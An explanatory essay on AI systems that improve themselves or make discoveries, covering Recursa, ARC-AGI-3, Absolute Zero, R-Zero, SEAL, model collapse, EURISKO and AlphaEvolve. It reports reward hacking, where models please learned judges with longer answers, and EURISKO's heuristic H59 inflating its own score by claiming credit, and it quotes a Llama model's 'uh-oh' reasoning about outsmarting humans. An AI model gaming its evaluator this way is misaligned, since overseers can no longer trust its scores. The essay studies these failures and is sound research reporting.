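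*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tested Disco103, a rule learned from many games, in less familiar tasks where an agent's partners are learning too. It compared the rule with MAPPO, a method designed by people, and found that the two responded differently to changing partners. Tuning their settings over 432 runs made almost no difference to Disco103's results, so the paper attributes its behaviour to the rule itself rather than to poor settings. Users therefore cannot always easily adjust how a learned rule behaves.

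### Learning a law firm's files

*Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba that keeps what it learns in a knowledge base made of text. The knowledge base has three parts: general instructions, "skills" that explain how to do particular kinds of work, and memories of what earlier attempts got wrong. The same language model does the tasks and revises the knowledge base. Its weights and the software that runs it don't change.

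The test used the files of an invented law firm, with 46 clients, 266 legal matters and 9,288 documents. Recursa first studied the files. Several copies of the model worked in parallel to summarise them, build a guide to where things were, and practise on questions they had made up. This produced 14 skills. Recursa then worked through 150 training tasks in a repeated cycle:

1. It attempted the tasks and received feedback.
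2. It looked for the causes of its failures.
3. It edited the instructions and skills.
4. It retried the affected tasks, along with a sample of those it had already passed, and kept an edit only if it fixed failures without causing new ones.

To save time, it divided the tasks by topic among several "learners" and merged their revisions. The table shows how many of 100 other tasks it then completed. A task counted as completed only if the answer met every requirement on the marking sheet.

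| Model | No learning | After studying the files | After the training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 30% | 33% | 55% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 35% | 34% | 46% |

Studying the files mostly saved effort, cutting the text the model had to read by roughly a fifth to a quarter. Practice produced the larger gains. One test question asked for the firm's latest signed merger or acquisition agreement with a "no-shop" clause, which restricts a seller from seeking other buyers. Before learning, Qwen accepted only clauses with that heading and chose a deal from May 2025. Afterwards it also read clauses headed "Exclusivity" or "No Solicitation", and found a deal from June.

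The 55% is the best test result from five rounds of learning. The other rounds scored 43% to 52%, still well above 30%. Zhu and colleagues also corrected 46 marking criteria that contradicted the questions or the documents. This hardly affects the comparison, since DeepSeek rises from 30% to 54% under the original criteria. The average share of criteria met rose much less, from 80% to 84%, so practice mainly turned nearly correct answers into fully correct ones.

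Both knowledge and better methods carried over here. The guide to the files is knowledge about one firm, while reading a clause for its substance is a method that should be useful at any firm. But all 250 tasks concerned the same firm, so the experiment cannot show how much would carry over to another, and it does not isolate the ability to learn. Recursa's memories are supposed to improve its later revisions. Testing that would require giving it a second firm's files and seeing whether it learned them faster than a fresh copy did.

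Zhu and colleagues describe other limits. The system depends on good source material and a capable model, uses a lot of computing power, and can spread mistakes in the data through what it learns. They have tried it in only a few domains, and a system that explores files and remembers what it finds may create privacy and security risks.

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classifies self-improving agents partly by whether the material they keep is meant for one setting or for use across domains. In Hyperagents, one of its examples, even the part that proposes improvements can change, so the improvement procedure itself might carry over to other domains.

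### When earlier learning gets in the way

Learning one thing can make a system worse at another than it would otherwise have been, which is called negative transfer. Forgetting occurs when new learning makes a system worse at something it could already do. Neural networks are prone to forgetting because training on a new task changes weights that earlier tasks depend on. Even successful transfer can be unwelcome if the skill that carries over is dangerous.

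Recursa's results include a case of negative transfer, though between tasks rather than whole fields. In one comparison, a single learner handled all 150 training tasks. After four rounds, the share of held-out tasks Qwen completed had fallen from 35% before any learning to 28%, and the share of criteria it met had fallen from 83% to 76%. Qwen also did worse on the tasks it had practised, so it had probably drawn bad lessons rather than only misapplied good ones. When several learners divided the same tasks, Qwen stayed above its starting point in every round.

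Even that arrangement lost some of its early gains. After the learners first merged their revisions, Qwen completed 71 of the 150 training tasks. Three rounds later it completed 56, and its score on the held-out tasks had dropped from 46% to 39%. Some of this may be chance, since a model's answers vary between runs, and DeepSeek did slightly better on the training tasks at the end than after the first merge. But a fall of 15 tasks looks like forgetting, even though Recursa rechecked a sample of earlier successes before keeping an edit. Because Recursa learns by rewriting text, its operators can at least read what changed and restore the first version, whereas changes to a network's weights are much harder to interpret.

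The same mechanism may help in one setting and hinder in another. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) trained agents with DiscoRL's rule on a simple catching game and then moved the reward. On a small grid, agents without the rule's auxiliary component relearned faster, by 0.125 on a normalised score. On a larger grid, they did worse by 0.245. When the reward stayed in place, removing the component made hardly any difference on the small grid, so it noticeably hindered agents there only when they had to relearn. The experiment compared two versions of the rule and included no agent that started afresh, so it does not prove negative transfer.

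### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can produce it by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. A program that plays chess well after 50 games has learned more efficiently than one that needed 50 million. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, accounting for its prior knowledge and experience and the difficulty of the tasks.

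Chollet's ARC-AGI tests apply this idea to unfamiliar problems that need no language or specialist knowledge. In each puzzle in the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the first version, and each puzzle in the second was solved by at least two members of the public.

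ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. A player has to discover by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026) that the score compares how many actions a system needs on each level with how many people need on their first try. A score of 100% means that the system finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

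The best official score rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in early July and 30.16% by the end of July. By November, three companies had models above 97%, as ARC Prize's *Results* show.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
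| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

The last two models are nearly equal on the puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. Evidently, a model that is good at inferring rules from examples is not necessarily good at finding them by experiment.

Part of such a gap can come from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. Zeng and colleagues obtained a larger effect with a harness called Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games,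 compared with 13% in ARC Prize's own test. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so the improvement came from a better way of learning that people had built outside the model.

These systems clearly learn within a game. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Small systems can learn too. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built one that scored 75.56% on the games using an open model that runs offline on a single graphics card. The system keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts, and nobody trained its weights on the test games.

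The scores are based on counting actions, which measures experience inside the game but leaves out a model's training, which may include many similar games. The human players had also had years of experience, though of a different kind. Chollet's full measure would account for all of this, but outsiders cannot apply it without knowing what the training data contained. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals. It is now considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation.

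## How a model trains on material it makes itself

For most of the systems described so far, people either supplied the practice tasks or wrote the program that generated them. A model can also make its own problems, answers or study texts and train on them, under a learning rule that its designers fixed. The best-known early success is AlphaZero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play chess, shogi and Go. DeepMind gave it only the rules, and it began with random moves. It became stronger than any human by playing against itself and learning from the results, a method researchers call self-play.

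Games suit self-play because they supply an opponent and a score. A copy of the program is always about as strong as the program, so the games stay close enough for it to learn from them. A beginner who played only grandmasters would lose every game and learn little about which moves were better. The score is always correct because the rules alone decide who has won.

A language model that practises mathematics or law has no such opponent or score, so it needs another source of suitably difficult problems and a way to mark its answers. In STaR, a method from 2022, people still did most of this work. The model wrote out its reasoning on a collection of questions, kept the attempts that reached the known answer, and trained on them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, points out that this kind of filter also keeps lucky guesses with bad reasoning.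 Newer methods don't need questions from people either, and *LongZero* (2026) traces these methods back to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor.

### Absolute Zero: a computer marks the answers

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, made one language model both set and solve problems about short Python programs. Each problem has three parts: a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. A typical cycle runs as follows:

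1. The model looks at a few of its earlier problems and writes a new program and input, under an instruction to make them different.
2. A computer runs the program twice. It rejects the problem if the program crashes, uses certain risky software packages or gives two different outputs. Otherwise, the output goes into the answer key.
3. The model tries to solve the problem with one part hidden, and the computer checks its answer.
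4. The model receives one reward for solving the problem and another for setting it, and trains on both.

Suppose the program adds up the even numbers in a list, so the input [3, 4, 6] gives the output 10. If the output is hidden, the model has to predict it. If the input is hidden, the model has to find a list that gives 10, and [10] is also correct because the computer only compares outputs. If the program is hidden, the model sees a short description and several pairs of inputs and outputs, and has to write a program that the computer tests on further pairs.

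The reward for solving is 1 for a right answer and 0 or less for a wrong one. The reward for setting a problem depends on s, the share of attempts in which the model solves it:

reward for setting = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

A problem that the model solves in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75, one that it solves in six earns 0.25, and one that it always or never solves earns nothing. Hard but solvable problems therefore earn the most, and the problems become harder as the model improves, much as AlphaZero's opponent grew stronger as AlphaZero did.

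The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training. The models had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code, and people had written the Python software that checks the answers. But Zhao and colleagues supplied no practice problems except one trivial program that returns its input unchanged. Training changes how the model sets problems, which is part of its inductive bias. The reward formulas and training algorithm stay fixed, however, so this is not recursive self-improvement.

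The table gives average scores, in per cent, on standard tests before and after this training. Model size is in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
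| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The gains in mathematics are striking because the model practised only on code. Models trained on human-written coding problems improved in mathematics by just 0.65 points on average. The 7-billion-parameter coder model had the best combined score of any model its size in the comparison, 1.8 points ahead of the next. In mathematics alone, however, several models trained on human-written mathematics problems scored higher, up to 45.8%.

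Most of the benefit seems to come from learning to solve problems rather than learning to set them. In a separate test on a general 7-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the overall average from 39.8% to 46.8%. When the model still set problems but was not trained to set them, the average reached 45.4%.

The Llama model sometimes produced alarming text while reasoning about a problem. In one case it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need human oversight. One sentence is poor evidence that a model has a lasting goal, but nothing in the cycle would have discouraged such text, since the rewards depend only on the problems, the answers and their format.

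### R-Zero: the model's own majority vote marks the answers

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the outside check. They made two copies of a language model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with the majority, the Challenger's reward is

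1 − 2 × |p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Without the penalty, a question earns the full reward of 1 when five answers out of ten agree, 0.6 when seven agree, and nothing when all ten do. The Challenger trains on this reward and then writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those on which three to seven answers agreed, and the Solver trains to give the majority answer. Then the cycle starts again.

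After three rounds of R-Zero, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 42.6% to 49.9% on mathematics tests and from 26.3% to 31.2% on general reasoning tests. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 48.6% to 53.7% in mathematics and from 32.0% to 34.5% in general reasoning. In the same comparison, the two models reached 46.4% and 52.7% in mathematics with Absolute Zero. R-Zero did slightly better without a computer to mark the answers, but it had the advantage of practising on mathematics rather than code.

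Majority voting fails when the Solver's most common answer is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 15, but the Solver says 12 five times, 15 three times and something else twice. The Challenger gets full marks for a well-chosen question, the question passes the filter, and the Solver then receives a reward every time it says 12, which makes it more likely to give that wrong answer again.

Such cases became more common as the questions got harder. Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check samples of the majority answers, and found that 79% were right after the first round, 69% after the second and 63% after the third. A check with Google's Gemini gave lower figures of 71%, 56% and 49% for those rounds, and 42% after a fourth. In that fourth round, the 4-billion-parameter model's score in mathematics fell from 49.1% to 46.5%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, performed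 best after one round.

Wrong answers do not fully explain the decline. The smallest model started getting worse when about 71% of its majority answers were still right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-made data also reduces variety or amplifies biases. In another test, one model played both roles, and its score fell from the second round on. By the third, only 33% of its majority answers were right. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but it gets the correct answers by running Python, so the model's blind spots cannot make them wrong.

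### SEAL: a model writes its own study notes

Both of these systems practise reasoning. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, which instead learns facts from a text. The model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it. It then trains on the passage and the notes, and answers questions without seeing the passage again. During practice, the model writes several sets of notes for each passage. The system trains a separate copy of the model on each set and tests each copy on the questions. The model then trains to write notes like those that led to the best answers.

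A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way for two rounds of 50 passages each. The table shows how many questions about new passages it then answered correctly, after learning the passages either one at a time or 200 together.

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes, before practice | 39.7% | 41.0% |
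| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a stronger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own notes, after practice | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped, which suggests that this kind of training works better when the same facts appear in several forms. With practice, the model's notes became about as useful to it as GPT-4.1's notes on single passages, and more useful on 200 passages.

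In a second test, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters chose how to vary the examples in a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1 and which settings to use when training on them. After practice, it succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, up from 20%. But the test used only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had picked because the model could solve them with the right settings, and it solved all eight when people chose the settings.

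SEAL is a case of meta-learning, since the model learns how to prepare material for its own later training. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, notes that the procedure for turning this material into new weights stays fixed. Scoring one set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the system has to train and test a whole model. When SEAL learns a series of passages, it gradually forgets the earlier ones. So far, it can practise only on passages that come with ready-made questions and answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions too, but then it would be marking itself, as R-Zero does.

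### Better checks and weaker ones

Chen and colleagues rank the sources of feedback that such systems use in a "verification hierarchy", from the most reliable to the least.

| Source of the score | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A program that checks every step of a proof | Few tasks can be put in this form |
| Running the answer | Software tests, compilers | Wrong answers can pass incomplete tests |
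| Learned judge | A model that grades another model's work | No better than the judge, and open to manipulation |
| The model's own signals | Its confidence, or agreement among its answers | Cheapest, and easiest to manipulate |

They find that the better the check, the stronger the self-improvement that researchers have demonstrated. They call this a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law", and the results above support that caution. R-Zero is at the bottom of the table and Absolute Zero is one row from the top, yet R-Zero achieved larger gains in mathematics over three rounds. The ranking is probably a better guide to how long improvement can last than to how large the gains are. Absolute Zero's answer key stays correct however hard the problems become, while R-Zero's becomes less accurate as its questions become more useful.

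Learned judges are popular because they can grade almost anything, including essays and advice. Around 2024, researchers built "self-rewarding" models, which write several answers, grade them and train to prefer the ones they graded highest. According to Chen and colleagues, model judges agree with people about 80% of the time, but tend to favour longer answers and answers like their own. If a judge prefers long answers, the model can learn to write longer ones, which raises its marks without improving its work. Scoring well on an evaluator without doing what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

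The survey also describes an experiment called the Mirror Loop, which tested self-criticism with no outside check. Models from three companies revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, as the models increasingly reworded what they already had. After a single outside check in the third round, their revisions began adding new information again. These models were not training, so the result applies only indirectly to systems like R-Zero, but it suggests that even an occasional outside check is valuable.

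Training can still fail with a good check. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model trained repeatedly on coding problems with a reliable test of each answer. Its success rate rose and then collapsed, in some runs almost to zero. The reward was accurate throughout, so the fault lay in the training process. Liu and colleagues also warn that a gain in one round does not guarantee a gain in the next.

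### How self-training goes wrong

R-Zero's wrong majority answers show how a training loop can reinforce its own errors. The danger is greatest when the same model produces and grades the answers, because it is likely to miss the mistakes it tends to make. One study in Chen and colleagues' survey found that rewards based on a model's confidence reinforce the mistakes it makes with the most confidence.

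Self-training can also lose variety. A model that earns a high reward for one kind of problem tends to keep setting that kind and learns little else. R-Zero and Absolute Zero, which both set their own problems, scored lower without a safeguard against this. When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty for similar questions, R-Zero's average in mathematics dropped from 49.1% to 45.8%. Absolute Zero's fell from 38.4% to 33.1% when the model was no longer shown its earlier problems before writing a new one.

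The best-known failure is model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models degenerate when each generation trains on the output of the one before, and that they lose the rare parts of the original data. This can happen even if every model learns the proportions in its training data exactly. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 documents concern a rare disease. A model trained on them writes 1,000 new documents, each with a 0.2% chance of being about the disease. The chance that none of them is about the disease is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. If that happens, no later model learns that the disease exists. The number of such documents can rise or fall from one generation to the next, but once it reaches zero it stays there. The chance that the disease has disappeared by the fifth generation is more than 50%.

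The usual reply is that nobody has to discard the original documents. If every generation trains on the original 1,000 as well as the new ones, the two documents about the disease always stay in the training data. Developers generally keep human data, so on this view Shumailov's experiment shows a mistake that is easy to avoid.

Later work has not settled the matter. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 argument by Hector Zenil that a system will degenerate if the *share* of outside information in its training falls towards zero. Keeping the original data would not be enough to prevent this. If a pool starts with 1,000 original documents and each generation adds another 1,000, the originals make up half of it after one generation but only a tenth after nine. But the survey also describes image generators that trained successfully on their own pictures once researchers controlled the build-up of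 errors, and a study in which self-play remained stable as long as researchers filtered the training data and tied the reward to something outside the model.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a completely closed loop degrades, but that no practical system has to be completely closed. Nobody yet knows how much outside information is enough. That information doesn't have to be human writing. Absolute Zero gets new information each time it runs a program, because the actual output may differ from what the model predicted. R-Zero gets nothing comparable after its initial training. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a variant of R-Zero that adds outside information by showing the challenger a few human-written examples and training the solver on a mixture of human and self-made problems.

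### Fields without an answer key

Self-training therefore works best in fields where a machine can check the answers, such as programming and much of mathematics, and research is concentrated there. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counted 45 self-improving systems from 2022 to August 2026 and found that 31 improved against a target that a machine could check, such as a set of tests or an answer key, while the other 14 had open targets. This is partly because experiments are quicker to run and easier to publish when marking is automatic. But Huang and colleagues also think R-Zero can't yet be used for creative writing and dialogue, because a majority vote means little where there is no single right answer.

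Some researchers are developing more kinds of checks. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), one copy of a model writes questions that another copy must answer with a search engine, so the material comes from real documents. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies self-training to images by having a model write code that draws the pictures for its questions. Laboratory experiments could provide checks in chemistry, although each takes far more time and money than running a program.

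Another possibility is that practice in fields with good checks will improve a model everywhere. There is some support for this, since Absolute Zero's training on code improved its model's mathematics, and R-Zero's training on mathematics improved its model's general reasoning. But the tests that measured these gains also had answer keys, which researchers needed for automatic scoring, so they are weak evidence of improvement at tasks without answer keys, such as judging which of two legal arguments is more persuasive. A machine can check part of a legal argument, such as whether a cited case exists and contains the quoted words. But a model trained against that check alone would learn to cite accurately and might not argue any better.

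## How machines search for new knowledge

Automated knowledge discovery aims to produce claims that are new, true and worth having, unlike the self-training systems above, which solve problems only to get better at solving them. A program can meet two of these conditions and fail the third. The statement that 48,271 × 90,317 = 4,359,691,907 is true and has probably never appeared in print, but it isn't worth having. Pythagoras' theorem is true and valuable but not new. A proposed cure for malaria may be new and would be very valuable, but most such proposals turn out to be wrong.

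Each condition needs its own test. Testing whether a claim is true requires a proof, an experiment or fresh data. Testing whether it is new requires comparing it with what people already know, which is difficult because the same idea can take many forms. In *EURISKO*, a 1983 paper on a discovery program of that name, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat reported that many of the program's "new" concepts were equivalent to ones it already had. Whether a claim is worth having is the hardest to test, and for most of the systems below, people decided that in advance.

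### Patterns and hypotheses

By the 1990s, companies and laboratories were collecting more data than their analysts could read. Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth wanted software to take over work such as that of planetary geologists, who searched images for craters by eye. Their paper, *From Data Mining to Knowledge Discovery in Databases* (1996), defines knowledge discovery as finding "valid, novel, potentially useful, and ultimately understandable patterns in data". The University of Regina's *Overview of the KDD Process* divides knowledge discovery into nine steps. Data mining, in which an algorithm extracts the patterns, is the seventh. In the earlier steps, people clean the data and choose the task and the algorithm. In the last two, they interpret the patterns and decide what to do with them.

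A pattern is valid if it also holds in new data. Suppose a hospital records 200 facts about each patient, which gives 19,900 pairs of facts that might be linked. If a statistical test gives a false positive once in 1,000 times, a program that tests every pair will flag about 20 pairs even if no links exist. Testing those 20 pairs on a second group of patients will rule out nearly all the false links.

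A pattern that holds up in more data can still mislead people about its cause. Patients who take a strong painkiller may die sooner than others because doctors give it to the sickest people, and more records of the same kind will only confirm the pattern. To learn whether the drug causes deaths, somebody has to propose that it does and then run a test that could show otherwise, such as a trial that assigns the drug at random. Data mining searches existing observations, while a program that tests hypotheses also has to choose which observation to make next.

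### AM and EURISKO

Lenat's first discovery program, AM, appeared in 1976. It began with elementary ideas about sets and with 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for inventing concepts and judging how interesting they were. Within an hour it rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts and theorems, as Lenat reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977).

*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) traces how the program AM reached some of its discoveries. One of AM's heuristics was to make a new concept from the overlap when some, but not all, examples of one concept were also examples of another. When AM examined the factors of numbers, it found that a few numbers had exactly two, as 7 has only 1 and 7, so it made these numbers, the primes, a concept. Another heuristic was to try an operation on a more interesting kind of input, so AM added primes together and found that the sums covered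 the even numbers. This led it to Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, though it had only examples and no proof.

AM found little that was new to mathematicians, and it eventually stopped producing good ideas. Lenat thought this was because its heuristics were fixed and suited set theory better than the fields it had moved into. Its successor, EURISKO, therefore treated heuristics as another subject to explore. In one case, EURISKO applied a rule for generalising anything with a record of success to a heuristic called H12, changing an "and" in its conditions to "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was no more useful. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One of these, which prohibited that kind of change, became permanent.

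This is a small case of recursive self-improvement, because the new rule governed EURISKO's later revisions. Lenat had also hoped EURISKO would rewrite the code that controlled its search, but every attempt introduced bugs.

EURISKO scored each heuristic for its worth, and the score of H59, one of its first inventions, quickly rose to 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat could not see why until he found that whenever any rule produced a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was reward hacking, and it was hard to stop because the heuristics could change any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard. Lenat finally moved a small part of the code to where the heuristics could not change it. Another new heuristic rated all machine-made heuristics worthless and marked them for deletion. This included itself, and EURISKO happened to delete it early.

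EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game in which players spent a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Most players entered about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO's fleet, based on designs it had tested in simulated battles, had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won the American tournament in 1981, and a different EURISKO fleet won in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat removed bad heuristics after each night's run and gave himself about 60% of the credit.

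Many of EURISKO's findings were loopholes in the game's rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. These findings were true of the game and helped win it, but, as Lenat acknowledged, they had little to do with real naval design.

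### Why the programs stalled

Lenat and Brown's 1984 paper *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* instead attributed AM's rise and decline to how the program represented its ideas. AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp. For example, the program for "set of sets" checked that something was a set and that each of its members was a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gives "list of lists", which also makes sense. Because Lisp is close to mathematics, small blind changes to short definitions often produced sensible concepts. But as AM built on its own results, the definitions grew from two lines to half a page, and most changes then produced nonsense.

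Heuristics had this problem from the start, since many ran to more than a page of code. EURISKO began to produce good ones only after Lenat divided them into small labelled parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. The choice of language matters here, as it does in Levin search, because a program that explores short expressions does well if good ideas are short in that language.

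Haase added that a discovery program must be able to work on its own results. AM arrived at the concept of numbers with a heuristic that replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, so that all lists of three items, for example, became identical. Lenat named these lists "numbers". But they had no internal structure for the heuristic to work on, so AM never used that heuristic again.

Nobody tested these explanations properly. In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an AI mailing list, Dietterich (1987) complained that researchers still did not know why AM had worked. By then Lenat had a third theory, that the programs lacked common-sense knowledge. Dietterich suspected something simpler, that AM's ways of combining concepts led into a region crowded with interesting ones. As support, he cited a program by a student, Weimin Shen, that rediscovered multiplication, square roots and logarithms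 by trying combinations exhaustively. If Dietterich was right, AM's discoveries reflect the nature of elementary arithmetic more than AM's skill. The density of good ideas does matter. When EURISKO designed computer circuits, about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, and Lenat thought that a rate of one in a billion would have made the task hopeless.

### A robot that did its own experiments

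AM and EURISKO could test their ideas inside a computer, but a biologist needs evidence from living things. *The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) described Adam, a robot that proposed hypotheses about brewer's yeast and tested them in an automated laboratory.

Adam worked on "orphan" enzymes, which biologists believed the yeast contained but could not link to specific genes. It used a logical model of the yeast's chemistry to propose which gene produced an enzyme. It then took suitable mutant strains from a collection and measured how fast they grew, because removing a gene needed to make an enzyme should affect growth in a predictable way. Adam produced 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Robotic Scientists Make First Discoveries* (2009). King's team confirmed its conclusions with manual experiments. Strickland (2009), in *I, for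 One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords*, counted 12 small discoveries, which King called modest but real.

Adam's builders had met two of the three conditions before Adam started. Its answers were likely to be new because nobody had matched these enzymes to genes, and worth having because biologists wanted the gaps filled. According to the University of Cambridge, people also helped build the model of the yeast's chemistry and designed the basic form of the experiments. Adam did the rest, proposing answers and finding out which were true.

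### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Large language models made it possible to revive Lenat's approach of changing programs and keeping the good ones. EURISKO's changes followed handwritten rules, which mostly failed on long pieces of code. A language model trained on a lot of code can suggest sensible changes even to long programs. Google DeepMind used language models this way in FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2024, and then in the more powerful AlphaEvolve.

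Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain the procedure. A person supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, in this case a piece of code. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
2. A language model proposes changes to the program.
3. The system makes the changes, runs the new program and has the evaluator score the result. Easy tests come first, so that bad candidates use little computing time.
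4. It stores the new program in the database, which favours high scores but also keeps some variety, since a mediocre program may contain an idea that helps later.

Suppose the aim is to choose as many whole numbers from 1 to 9 as possible without including three that are evenly spaced, such as 2, 5 and 8. The evaluator checks every group of three chosen numbers. If any group is evenly spaced, the score is 0; otherwise, the score is how many numbers were chosen. Each program goes through the nine numbers in some order and keeps every number that does not form an evenly spaced three with two it has already kept.

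| Order | Numbers chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest first | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 4 |
| Largest first | 9, 8, 6, 5 | 4 |
| From both ends in turn: 1, 9, 2, 8, 3, 7, 4, 6, 5 | 1, 9, 2, 8, 4 | 5 |

A model that sees the first two programs might combine them into the third. The score of 5 proves that a set of five numbers exists, but not that five is the most possible. Here a computer can easily try all 512 sets and confirm that five is the maximum. With the numbers from 1 to 100, there are more than 10³⁰ sets, too many to try, so a high score would not rule out a higher one.

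The evaluator must also check every requirement. If it left out the rule that numbers must be from 1 to 9, a program could list 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, never including three evenly spaced numbers, and raise its score without limit. EURISKO exploited the war game's rules in much the same way. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts using AlphaEvolve and found that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions.

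Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touched a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

The most notable result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or tables of numbers, with 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve's method also works for complex numbers and is the first such improvement in 56 years. The saving grows with size because one can divide a large matrix into blocks and apply the method at each level. A matrix with 1,024 rows and columns has five levels, so the new method needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's ((48/49)⁵ ≈ 0.90). The evaluator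 rounded the method's coefficients to whole or half numbers before checking it, to ensure that the answer was exact.

AlphaEvolve also improved Google's own computing. It found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers, on average, 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centres. It also found a better way to divide up a matrix calculation used in training Gemini, Google's language model. The calculation ran 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Because AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models, a model helped to speed up the training of its successors. But people chose the target and put the result into use, and AlphaEvolve's search procedure stayed the same, except that the model can revise the instructions in its own prompts. Without this feature, AlphaEvolve did worse on the matrix problems.

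The method no longer depends on one company or on vast numbers of attempts. FunSearch needed millions of suggestions from its language model, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. The Japanese company Sakana AI reports that its program ShinkaEvolve solved hard optimisation problems with 150. These figures are not directly comparable because the problems differ. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

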